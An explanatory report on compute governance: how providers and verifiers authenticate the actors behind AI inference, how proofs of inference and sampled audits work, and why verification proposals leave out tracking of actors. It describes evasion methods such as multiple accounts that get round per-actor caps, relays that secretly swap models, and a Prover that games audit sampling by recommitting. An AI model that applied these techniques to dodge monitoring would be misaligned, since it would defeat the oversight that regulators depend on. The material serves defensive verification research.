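# Authenticating and Authorising Actors in AI Compute Governance

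## Actors, credentials and the chain from a person to a computation

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. Large AI models run on specialised chips, mostly in data centres, and a government can count and inspect chips more easily than software. So far the rules have focused on training, the long computation that produces a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared these rules and found that none attaches an obligation to inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs.

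That gap matters more than it used to, because developers and users can now raise a model's abilities after training. They can connect it to tools and memory, or spend more computation when it is used (test-time compute) by letting it reason at length and attempt a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers. These figures are not measurements, but a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below both thresholds. Regulators who want to reach it have to make rules for inference, where customers are harder to identify. A large training run usually has a large, identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of many small requests, often generated by software, from customers whom the company serving the model may know only by an email address.

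Research on how to check such rules is called verification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers verification of agreements between states. The Initiative defines verification as demonstrating to one actor that another is following rules both have agreed on. The party that has to demonstrate compliance is the Prover, and the party that checks is the Verifier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) catalogues unsolved technical problems. Its entries under verification concern training data, chips, workloads, models, audits and AI-generated content, but none concerns the person or organisation that requested a computation. The closest entry, on authorising the use of dangerous capabilities during inference, is listed under security.

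### Authentication, authorisation and auditability

An actor is the person, organisation or state on whose behalf a computation runs. A provider is a company that rents out computing power or sells access to a model, and an account is the provider's record of a customer. A credential is whatever a party presents to confirm its identity, such as a password, a secret key or a signed certificate. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish three concepts in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Authentication confirms an entity's identity. Authorisation determines what an authenticated entity may do. Auditability lets others inspect the claims and credentials and check that nobody has altered them.

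*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary chatbot request works. The user signs in, and the service issues a token that the user's browser or app attaches to every later request. The provider's server checks the token, looks up the account, and compares the request with the account's permissions and remaining allowance. It then passes the prompt to the model, returns the output and records the usage against the account. Checking the token is authentication, and comparing the request with permissions and allowance is authorisation. The server deals only with the account throughout, and the usage record gives an auditor something to examine later.

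Claims of authentication should specify what was authenticated, because a provider can authenticate a key, an account or a chip without authenticating any person. Claims of attribution, which link a computation or its output to a source, should likewise specify the kind of source, since it may be a model, an account or an actor. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, go further than an ordinary login by requiring a company to establish and record who the customer is.

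### From actor to chip

To attribute a computation to an actor, an investigator has to establish five links: actor to account, account to credential, credential to request, request to the deployed model that processed it, and model to the chip it ran on.

The link between an actor and an account depends on what the provider asked for at registration. South and colleagues list some ways to tie a digital authorisation to a person: an email account, a more robust digital identity, or a user account inside an organisation. An email address shows only that somebody controls an inbox. Ansari found that the four large providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) all identify accounts and trace requests, but describes this as "not full regulatory KYC". Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents only in defined circumstances.

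False registration breaks this link, and account sharing obscures it because the log shows one customer where several people use the account. The reverse case is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many by holding many accounts or identities. Hou and colleagues examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free chatbot access as a service for other programs, and traced 1,588 routes by which the projects obtain answers. On 304 of those routes (19.1 per cent), the software could select or rotate accounts, so an operator with several accounts can draw on several free allowances. Each request passes authentication, but the total exceeds what one user is allowed. These figures describe program code and don't measure how many operators actually use multiple accounts. Providers evidently expect some to do so, since 35 of the 62 services whose terms the researchers examined restrict multiple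 accounts or repeated claims to free allowances. A provider can enforce such a restriction only if it can recognise a customer who returns under another account.

A provider can reliably link a credential to an account because it issued the credential and knows which account it belongs to. But an ordinary API key, a secret string that a program sends with its requests, works for anyone who has it, so the provider logs a thief's requests under the victim's account. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 million websites and found 1,748 exposed credentials for 14 providers, including cloud and payment services. The credentials often stayed exposed for months or years. The figure covers web services in general, so it doesn't give a rate for AI accounts, but keys to AI models work the same way.

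A valid key shows that the sender of a request held the key, but not that the sender wrote the request or wants the answer. When the request comes from someone else, the usual reason is that the sender is reselling access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models under the seller's own credentials, including to customers in regions where the model's maker does not offer it. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17. Not all the customers are criminals, and the study found that 187 academic papers had used these services. The model provider sees only the reseller's key, so its records don't identify the reseller's customers. The reseller may or may not know who they are.

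At the fourth link, the customer cannot tell which model answered the request. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, compared 20 such intermediaries, which they call relays, with the official versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A relay's operator can read the request, forward it to a different model and still put the expected model name on the reply. The researchers flagged nine of the 20 relays, including seven of the ten low-price ones, because their answers for at least one model differed enough from the official version's. They retested 35 relay-model pairs after 11 to 18 days and found that seven had gained or lost a flag, so a single test is weak evidence either way. Zhang and colleagues used behavioural fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers with the known habits of candidate models, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed. They caution that a match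 supports a claim about which model ran but does not prove it.

The link from model to chip has the best technical basis. In remote attestation, a chip uses a private key stored in its hardware to sign a statement about the code it is running. A Verifier can then check the signature without knowing where the machine is. This depends on the key staying in the chip, because if the Prover copies it, another machine can produce the same signature. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also notes that Nvidia did not design the confidential-computing feature of its Hopper chips, which relies on remote attestation, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Customers of commercial models see little attestation evidence. Ansari found that none of four providers exposes it through its model API.

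Strong evidence at one end of the chain does not make up for weak evidence at the other. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an AI agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model on a machine that somebody has tampered with. The credential proves identity, and attestation proves the integrity of the computing environment. Conversely, an untampered chip will correctly run an approved model for a thief. Anyone who wants to evade attribution has to break only one link, and opening a second account is surely easier than extracting a key from silicon.

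All five links also presuppose a provider that keeps honest records. Ansari rates account identification as inadequate against a state that runs models on its own servers, because no outside company is then in a position to do the identifying. (The ratings are largely one author's judgement; a second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.)

### A log entry, field by field

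Suppose an investigator obtains the following entry from a provider's log. The values are invented. The entry resembles what the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls a minimal inference transcript, with a key identifier and a chip signature added. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model fingerprint here is a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the model's data. If anyone alters the data, the string no longer matches. This kind of fingerprint is much stricter than the behavioural fingerprints described above.

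| Field | Value | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key identifier | key 4471 | The sender held a secret that the provider had issued to a certain account | Who held the secret, and for whom |
| Model fingerprint | 9c1e… | This exact model answered, if trustworthy code recorded the value | Whether somebody changed the answer on its way to the reader |
| Token count | 1,200 in, 38,000 out | The size of the exchange, as the recording software counted it | Where the input came from |
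| Chip signature | valid | A chip with a genuine key ran the stated code, if nobody has copied the key | Who was using the machine |

It is easy to read too much into the token count, even though it looks like the simplest of the four fields. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the official services, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. At the six services where the researchers could see an account balance, the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent, and at one of them the charges included the surplus tokens. A count can therefore match the invoice exactly without reliably showing how much the customer sent. The count also does not measure computation directly, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

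Even if every field is correct, the same entry could have come about in several ways. An employee of the account holder may have made the request for work, someone may have used a key they found on a web page, a reseller may have passed on a stranger's question, or an AI agent may have acted on authority delegated by its user. If the next line of the log shows key 4472, the investigator cannot tell from the two lines whether the same actor made both requests. The provider may hold other clues, such as payment details, but they are outside the entry and someone has to interpret them.

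### Which rules need an actor

How much this matters depends on the rule, because the rules below differ sharply in what the checker has to know about whoever made the request. Most of them come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's list of sample rules for inference in data centres.

| Rule | What the checker must know about the requester |
|---|---|
| Only approved models may run | Nothing |
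| Every output must be attributable to a governed model | Nothing |
| No single request may use more than a set number of tokens | Nothing |
| No model may answer questions on a banned topic | Nothing, while the ban has no exceptions |
| Only certain users may put sensitive questions to a certain deployment | That the requester belongs to the permitted group |
| No actor may use more than a set amount of test-time compute | Which requests, across all accounts, come from the same actor |

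The log entry above is nearly enough to check the first three rules. It doesn't identify people, which is an advantage because a Verifier can check these rules without learning anything about customers. States may also write rules that hold a chip's owner responsible for everything that runs on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a known institution, such as a state, could take public responsibility for particular chips. When the owner is the responsible actor, nobody has to identify the customer.

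The ban on topics becomes a rule about who is asking once it makes exceptions for certain requesters. Someone hired to repair a piece of software and someone who means to break into it may send identically worded requests to find its weaknesses. To allow only the repairer's request, the checker needs proof that the requester is entitled to ask. That proof does not have to include a name, but a borrowed or stolen credential would supply it just as well.

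Enforcing a cap on each actor's use requires the checker to know when two requests come from the same source, which proof of entitlement does not show. For example, Anthropic's lowest usage tier, by Ansari's account, allows an organisation 30,000 input tokens a minute. An actor who registered ten organisations could use 300,000 without any account exceeding its limit. A limit on accounts therefore works as a limit on actors only if somebody can keep the number of accounts per actor small.

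## How inference can be verified without knowing the user

A Verifier can learn which model answered a request, on what hardware and at what length, without learning anything about the person who sent it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's scheme for regulating inference in data centres relies on this. The scheme is designed for states that distrust one another and use AI for military and intelligence work, so the Prover wants to keep its prompts and answers secret, and the Verifier wants to keep its tests secret. It applies only to hardware that the parties have brought under its rules and proves nothing about computation elsewhere.

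### Plan, transcript and proof

The Prover starts with an inference plan, a declaration of what it will run and within what limits. The plan can include the model or its fingerprint, the identities of the chips, the topics that users may raise, and budgets for tokens, memory and test-time compute. Ideally, the plan is precise enough for software to test the deployment against it. Even a short plan can be useful, since a fingerprint and a list of chips are enough to check a rule that only approved models may run.

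An inference transcript records one exchange, either in full or in a minimal form like the log entry in the previous section. If a plan names the model with fingerprint 9c1e… and allows 50,000 output tokens per request, that entry passes, because the model wrote 38,000.

So far nothing stops the Prover from writing a false transcript. A proof of inference is evidence that the declared model produced the recorded output from the recorded input. One kind is a remote attestation signature, which is fast but requires the Verifier to trust the hardware behind it. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which is slower but more robust, and shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2025 the Initiative judged that only attestation was fast enough for use at scale.

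### Checks before, during and after inference

Before inference, the Prover can show that its hardware has an approved configuration and accepts only code with the right signature. The Verifier can also test the plan, and the production hardware can stay locked until it receives a signed plan. These controls have to cover groups of connected chips, since a single chip may hold only part of a large model.

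*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to build such controls. Each AI chip would be put in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read everything that goes in or out. The second processor could sign claims about the chip's workload or block a computation that breaks a rule, and processors in different enclosures could combine their evidence. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. The signed claims would describe a device and its workload, but would not identify the user.

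Checks during inference can use data that is too bulky or too sensitive to store, such as intermediate calculations. They can also stop a forbidden answer before it reaches the user. But they slow the service down, and the Verifier has to place its secret tests on the Prover's own machines.

There is more time to check inference after it has finished. A separate facility can run a full copy of the model on the recorded input, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), and see whether it produces the same output. But forbidden inference may go unnoticed for a while. A state worried about exposing its secrets may still insist on a delay, and its rivals may have to choose between a delayed check and no agreement.

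Exact repetition is difficult because small numerical differences between runs can change the output even when everyone is honest. *DiFR* (2025) instead measures how far the recorded tokens diverge from those of a trusted copy with the same seed. Its test case was a provider that secretly compresses the model's numbers to four bits to save money. Within 300 tokens, the method separated honest from compressed output with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. It adds no overhead for the provider, but the Verifier needs a copy of the model, and companies with secret models will not share one. The Initiative therefore proposes a verification facility that both sides have inspected.

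### Auditing a random sample

Repeating every inference would roughly double computing costs, so the Initiative suggests checking a random subset. The production system saves each transcript and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. The Verifier chooses which transcripts to examine only after the commitments are published. The Prover then reveals those transcripts, and the Verifier checks that they match the commitments and comply with the plan.

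If a share *f* of all inferences breaks a rule, and the Verifier samples *n* of them and recognises every violation it sees, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of inferences use a forbidden model and the Verifier samples 5,000. The chance that all 5,000 are clean is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so the Verifier has about a 99.3 per cent chance of catching at least one violation. The total volume of traffic hardly affects this chance. For a provider that handles 10 million requests a day, 5,000 is one request in 2,000. If the Verifier recognises only half of the violations in its sample, its chance of catching at least one falls to about 92 per cent.

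A small sample will probably miss rare violations. If only ten of the 10 million requests use the forbidden model, a sample of 5,000 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one. For a 95 per cent chance, the Verifier would have to examine roughly a quarter of the day's traffic. The Initiative warns that a small amount of use might be enough for something as dangerous as a biological weapon.

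*IMMACULATE* (2026), which also audits selected requests, defends sampling by arguing that a provider that cheats to save money gains only if it cheats on a substantial share of requests. This is a good argument about a company that swaps in a cheaper model, but it doesn't apply to a state that wants to run only a few secret queries.

The Prover also must not be able to predict the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) tested how a Prover could cheat if it can. The paper's method divides a single inference into chunks, commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, and then proves that a few selected chunks are correct. In one experiment, the commitments determined which chunks to prove, so the Prover could predict the selection. Acting as a dishonest Prover, the researchers falsified an intermediate value and recommitted it until the selection missed the two chunks that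 the change had made invalid. Even when the selection covered ten of 25 chunks, this took three attempts on average. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small, older model.

The remedy is to take the random choice from an outside source after the Prover has committed. Lim and Yong add that the auditor must accept only one set of commitments per request, because a Prover that had registered several could wait for the random choice and then use whichever set suited it best.

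Sampling also cannot find an inference that the Prover never recorded. The Initiative relies on the hardware for a complete record, since it could keep a ledger of every model ever loaded into memory and commit to all the data passing in and out.

### One actor with twenty accounts

Suppose a rule limits each actor to 20,000 requests a day and every request uses the same amount of computation, so the rule caps test-time compute. An actor who opens 20 accounts and sends 10,000 requests from each in a day makes 200,000 requests, ten times the limit.

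The Verifier again samples 5,000 of the day's 10 million transcripts, about 100 of which come from this actor. All 100 have an approved model, a permitted length and a valid proof of inference. Since no transcript breaks a rule, *f* is zero, and so is the chance of finding a violation. Examining all 10 million transcripts would not help, because the breach is in the actor's total, which no single transcript contains.

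A larger sample would therefore not solve the problem, but a reliable label for the actor would. An actor who kept to the limit would appear about ten times in the sample, so a label that appeared 100 times would stand out. Account identifiers would not reveal the excess, because they split the 100 transcripts into 20 groups of about five. Five transcripts correspond to 10,000 requests a day, which is well within the limit.

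### What the Initiative leaves to authentication

The Initiative lists seven sample rules for inference, five of which appear in the table in the previous section. Of the other two, one would let a military show that it complies without revealing anything else, including where its computers are. The other combines several kinds of conditions, such as the identity of users. The rule on permitted topics can also restrict the language of an exchange, because some attacks use languages in which a model has had little training. Only two of the seven rules always depend on who makes the request. One restricts sensitive queries to specific users, and the other caps each actor's test-time compute.

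Attributing an output to a governed model is different from attributing a request to an actor. Suppose an investigator wants to trace a fraudulent email. If she can search a record of everything that governed models have written, she may find the matching transcript and so identify the model. The Initiative notes that this works imperfectly, since the user can reword the text before sending it. Even a perfect match identifies only the model, and she still has to trace the request to an account and the account to an actor.

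The Initiative discusses requesters' identity in two footnotes. The first is in the part of the inference plan that sets limits for different categories of users. The categories could include premium accounts, government agencies and white hat cybersecurity companies, which look for security flaws to fix them. Each category would have its own plan, and its members would be "identified via standard digital authentication and authorization techniques". According to the footnote, serving many categories through one interface might be inadvisable for security reasons.

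According to the second footnote, the rule on test-time compute requires "tracking actors themselves via a verified authentication and authorization system", which is "a topic outside of this report's scope".

The first footnote concerns sorting accounts into categories, while the second concerns enforcing a cap on each actor. Providers already sort accounts when customers log in, and it does no harm if one customer has two premium accounts. Under a cap, however, a second account could let an actor exceed its limit. The category must also be verified. A standard login is enough for the provider, but in this scheme the provider may be the Prover or under the Prover's control. It could place a military unit in the category for cybersecurity companies, and every later check would then apply the wrong plan, even if the check itself worked correctly. The first footnote therefore relies on an unstated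 assumption that a Verifier from another state would have independent evidence that the provider had assigned the category honestly.

### Better proofs since 2025

Proofs of inference have improved quickly since the Initiative published its scheme. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that zkLLM, the cryptographic system the Initiative cites as an example, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes per proof. However, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (April 2026) still put the computing resources needed for full cryptographic proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times those needed for inference.

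In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that regulators who require approved models could use such proofs.

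Two other systems appeared in the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies from models with about 32 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves random samples of the computation and leaves the provider's normal service unchanged. The costs in the table have different baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

| System | Source | Model tested | Cost of proof | How often the proven version picks the same next token as the ordinary model |
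|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B, one run | 21 minutes to commit to 163 chunks and prove five | 84.8 to 84.9 per cent, measured on the much smaller TinyLlama |
| FlashProve | Help Net Security for cost, Solberg for accuracy | Llama 4 Maverick | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | 90.6 and 93.2 per cent on two sets of text |
| Sable | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the time of inference | 86.3 per cent |
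| FlashProve-Next | Song | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time | Not applicable, since it checks the ordinary model within a tolerance |

The last column shows a limitation of the first three systems. Their proofs need exact integers, but ordinary models calculate with floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies between machines. The proofs therefore apply to an integer version of the model. A provider has to serve that version to its customers or accept that the proof describes a slightly different model from the one the customers used. The integer version may be only slightly worse. On two related models, Solberg found that it scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

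Song avoids the integer version but has to tolerate some wrong computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip the computation for just under half of a response, or replace just under half of its tokens, and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth multiplies the cost by about 6.6. The default settings catch a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but a regulator who wanted assurance about every token would need a stricter check.

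Lim and Yong's run on the 70-billion-parameter model is best read as a demonstration. They proved two fixed chunks and three chosen at random from the other 161, so a single faulty chunk among those 161 had a 1.9 per cent chance of being selected. An auditor would need 160 independent audits to have a 95 per cent chance of selecting it. Running the integer model took about 13.5 hours for an exchange of at most eight tokens. The company that employs Lim and Yong plans to use the method commercially.

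Secrecy also matters if the Prover is a state or a company with a closed model. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so recommends the system for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture.

Even if proving a request costs 72 times as much as running it, the total is bearable when only a sample is proved. Proving 5,000 of 10 million requests of average length would add about 3.6 per cent to the provider's computing bill. The Initiative's judgement about speed therefore still holds for proving every request, but much less so for proving a sample. Length is now the tighter constraint. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens and Sable's longest test was 16,384, whereas the exchange in the log entry ran to more than 39,000. A limit on test-time compute is meant to control long exchanges like that one.

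### Where the user appears in these schemes

None of this progress helps identify the actor behind a request. Lim and Yong define a registrar who records the approved model, a worker who runs it, and an auditor. Their identifier for an audit session links the model, the request, the answer and the sampling policy, but does not include the customer. *NanoZK* (2026), another proposal for zero-knowledge proofs, does include a user, defined as whoever submits the prompt and expects the answer. Its auditor may be a regulator, a compliance firm or the user.

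Song has a provider, tenants and verifiers. Tenants send requests and receive responses with proofs, which they can pass on to anyone. A session identifier and random numbers from both the provider and the tenant tie each proof to a particular exchange and stop the provider from reusing an old answer. This would work equally well if one person controlled every tenant.

These definitions suit the problem they were written for, in which a provider might cheat its customers. The customer needs protection and has no reason to prove who it is. A cap on each actor's use must instead guard against the customer, which may hide behind several accounts even when the provider is entirely honest. Song considers dishonest tenants only as accomplices of a provider that wants a false response accepted. The actor with 20 accounts wants correct responses from the approved model, and all 200,000 proofs would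 be valid.

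## Why verification proposals leave the tracking of actors out

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sets the tracking of actors aside in a footnote and gives no reason there. Researchers who design verification schemes rarely mention the omission at all. Six other works show how they usually set their scope. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI development and deployment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines features that manufacturers could build into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a separate paper from *Beyond Training*,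 rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms. The other two are the secure-enclosure design by Petrie and colleagues and the catalogue of open problems by Reuel and colleagues.

| Work | What it covers | Where the actor appears |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Several kinds of international AI agreement, including rules on inference | Expressly out of scope where a rule requires tracking actors |
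| Shavit | Large training runs on specialised chips | A directory of chip owners, and an ethical objection to policing individuals' computers |
| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code in large-scale AI | Organisations that own or use large clusters, and a suggestion for dividing blame between provider and customer |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Reports on training and inference, cluster configuration, chip location and licences | Developers and chip owners |
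| Petrie and colleagues | Workloads, locations and licences of chips | Chip owners, the bodies that set the rules, and end users with private access |
| Reuel and colleagues | Open technical problems in AI governance | User logs under "access" and authorisation under "security" |
| Ansari | Monitoring, verification and enforcement through hardware and its providers | Identity checks on cloud customers, under "monitoring" |

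### Exclusion, silence and one exception

Only the Initiative expressly excludes tracking actors. Shavit's objection is narrower, since a government can leave home computers alone and still require a data centre to know who rents its machines. Neither O'Gara and colleagues nor Petrie and colleagues rule out identity checks, but none of the mechanisms in their overviews identifies a user. This omission is not evidence that they considered identity checks and rejected them.

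Baker and colleagues exclude the tracking of actors by the way they define their scope. Their methods cover any rule that policymakers can state in terms of measurable properties of models, data and code. They restate nine sample rules in this form, and none depends on who sends a request. One rule would restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes, and its restated version limits data, such as weapons data. That version would apply to a model or a prompt with military content, but not to a military user whose prompts looked civilian.

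In the design by Petrie and colleagues, checking a device can take the place of checking an actor. One application would confine powerful models to approved devices, so that a state could show that its civilian AI runs only in known civilian data centres and not secretly in military systems. This would give rivals some assurance about where the model runs, but it would not stop a military officer from logging in to a civilian data centre remotely.

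Reuel and colleagues define verification as checking claims about AI systems, including how the systems behave and how developers built them. Claims about customers fall outside this definition, which may explain why Reuel and colleagues leave requesters out of their entries on verification.

The clearest exception is Ansari, who lists KYC checks by cloud providers. These would cover a customer's key personnel, its stated purpose and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Ansari rates the checks as feasible in the near term and says their main weakness is that a customer can split its work among several providers or countries. But the six mechanisms the paper classes as verification concern chips, training runs and physical facilities. On-site auditors could perhaps examine customer records too, but Ansari does not give them that task. Even this proposal therefore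 uses the customer file as a source of information without assigning anyone to verify it.

### Reasons for the separation

Some authors give reasons for their scope. This report infers the other reasons from how the schemes work, and no author in this group gives them for leaving users out.

Scale is the reason authors state most plainly. O'Gara and colleagues argue that only a handful of actors work at the frontier of AI, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that governing them is more feasible and desirable than governing many startups and academics. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules on those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. They see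 this partly as an advantage, because it limits government overreach, but they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when few people use it.

This reasoning works well for training, where whoever runs the cluster is usually the actor that matters, but poorly for inference. Two thousand chips running for 60 days provide 2.88 million chip-hours. A customer that ran ten of those chips continuously over the same period would use 14,400 chip-hours, or 0.5 per cent of the total. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise using methods based on sampling and approximation. A customer could therefore exceed a personal limit many times over and still use too little compute for their framework to detect.

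Several authors also raise privacy concerns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that governing the use of models will require much more private or security-sensitive information than governing their development. O'Gara and colleagues worry that hardware mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance, and Reuel and colleagues make a similar point about people who use advanced hardware for legitimate purposes. None of them claims that user records are more sensitive than model records. The opposite may be true for an AI company, since Baker and colleagues describe model weights and algorithms as the core intellectual property of AI laboratories. But a leaked customer file harms people who had no say in the treaty, and a prompt reveals far more when it is linked to a name.

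Privacy is a reason for care, but it doesn't justify leaving users out altogether. Baker and colleagues already want Provers to declare usage data, and they propose analysing these declarations on computers that both sides have secured. The computers would take in a great deal of information and release little more than a finding of compliance. They could also count requests per customer and report only whether anyone had exceeded the limit, provided that the customer records were accurate.

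A third reason, inferred rather than stated in the proposals, is that hardware can attest to code but not to who holds a key. A chip's signature is evidence about the running code because the signing key is in the same device. The customer's key may be in a phone elsewhere, and no measurement of the chip will show who is holding the phone. The attested code could include the login check, which would let a Verifier confirm that the machine had refused every request without a valid credential. However, the Verifier would still need some other way to find out who had received the credentials.

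Like the proofs of inference in the previous section, these schemes guard against a dishonest operator rather than a dishonest user. This reason for leaving out the tracking of actors is again largely inferred, although Baker and colleagues ask how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They suggest a duty to report violations, since a provider or host government can reasonably be expected to notice one before an international Verifier does. A report could indicate that the customer is at fault, and a failure to report could indicate that the provider is complicit.

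When one actor holds 20 accounts and uses half the allowance on each, an honest provider sees 20 customers and has nothing to report. If the accounts are later traced to one actor, the provider looks complicit because it reported nothing. A dishonest provider could invent a customer and report it for something the provider did itself. Reporting helps to assign blame only if the provider knows its customers and the Verifier can check that they exist.

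It is also reasonable to leave authentication to the specialists who already work on it. The Initiative implies this by relying on standard techniques to sort users into categories, but it does not give this as its reason for excluding actor tracking. However, a treaty could not simply adopt those techniques, because they do not solve the problems of multiple accounts and false records.

The last reason is that treaties bind states. Baker and colleagues note that a government acting as the Prover could constrain the companies in its territory. One could argue from this that verification can ignore users, because if each state answers for everyone under its jurisdiction, a foreign Verifier needs to know only what the state as a whole has done. Nuclear safeguards already work in roughly this way.

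### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its document INFCIRC/153 (1972) is the model for the safeguards agreements that non-nuclear-weapon states conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires each state to maintain a system to account for and control nuclear material. The Agency verifies the state's findings, partly through independent measurements and observations. The state still decides which companies and people inside the country may handle the material.

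Baker and colleagues based their framework on one from the IAEA. They similarly ask whether a state's declarations, in this case about AI computing, are accurate and complete. They also note that the IAEA detects apparent violations but refers them to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. There is therefore precedent for dividing the work among institutions.

In an AI version, a national authority could register customers and record their use of computing power, while an international body checked the national accounts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this indirect verification. One of its examples is an international organisation that judges how completely states have written international standards into domestic law, as happens in civil aviation, shipping and finance. The Initiative does not choose between direct and indirect checks, but it expects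 Verifiers to prefer direct ones, which give more reliable information, and Provers to prefer indirect ones, which make it easier to protect secrets.

The nuclear model suits chips well. Ansari compares a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction with nuclear material accountancy. An inspector can count the chips in a hall and check their identifiers against the registry. The model could also suit a limit on a whole country's inference, because the Verifier would not need to divide the total among users.

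Checking a state's own accounts, as nuclear inspectors do, works badly for a limit on each actor. Inspectors who doubt a state's nuclear accounts can measure the material themselves, but they would have nothing to measure that shows which actor made each request. For example, a national register might list 20 customers with 10,000 requests each when a single actor made all 200,000. The data centre's own count would also be 200,000, so comparing the totals would not reveal that the names are wrong.

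Actors are also hard to track across borders because a customer, unlike a kilogram of plutonium, can be registered in two countries at once. If two states each allow 20,000 requests per actor per day, someone who registers in both can make 40,000 while both registers remain accurate. The states would have to compare their registers to discover this, and rival states may be unwilling to exchange lists of their citizens and companies.

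The nuclear rule also depends much less on individual identity. Diverting material to a weapon breaks the agreement no matter which laboratory in the country does it. Some proposed AI rules, by contrast, would permit an action by one person and forbid the same action by another.

Finance may be a closer model. The Initiative mentions the mutual evaluations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In these evaluations, experts from some states assess how well another state complies with the standards, which include the checks that banks perform on customers. Visiting experts could judge whether a country supervises its AI providers properly, but they would probably not notice a single customer file that the country's intelligence service had carefully forged.

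### Rules that depend on who is asking

The best objection to separating verification from the tracking of actors is that someone repairing software and someone breaking into it can send identical requests about its weaknesses. The Initiative itself raises this objection, using the example of white hat and black hat hackers. A Verifier could have the complete transcript, a perfect proof of inference and an untampered chip, and still be unable to tell whether the request was lawful.

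Lawmakers could avoid the problem by writing a rule that treats everyone alike, but a total ban on using models to look for weaknesses would deprive defenders of one way to find them before attackers do. Letting everyone use models for this purpose would give attackers the same help.

A better solution is to attach a credential to the request. A credential is data, so a rule that every prompt about software weaknesses must carry a valid one is the kind of rule about data that Baker and colleagues want to verify. The Verifier could sample transcripts and look for missing or invalid credentials, while a different institution decided who should have them. This keeps the two tasks separate, but the agreement now has to cover the second institution as well. If that institution gave credentials to anyone who asked, the rule would restrict no one, even though every transcript passed the check.

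Knowing who the requester is may not be enough either. A security company hired to test one firm's systems has no permission to test a competitor's. An authorisation would have to identify both the tester and the system being tested, and somebody would have to confirm that the system's owner had agreed.

### When the operator keeps the records

The other serious objection is that the Prover usually controls the customer records and can miscategorise users. For example, if the agreement restricts a model to civilian users, the Prover can record a missile unit as a hospital.

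The checks that work for models do not reveal a false name in the record. If the Verifier repeats the inference exactly, the answer will be the same whether the record names a hospital or a missile unit, because the name was not used in the calculation. A cryptographic commitment would only preserve the false name.

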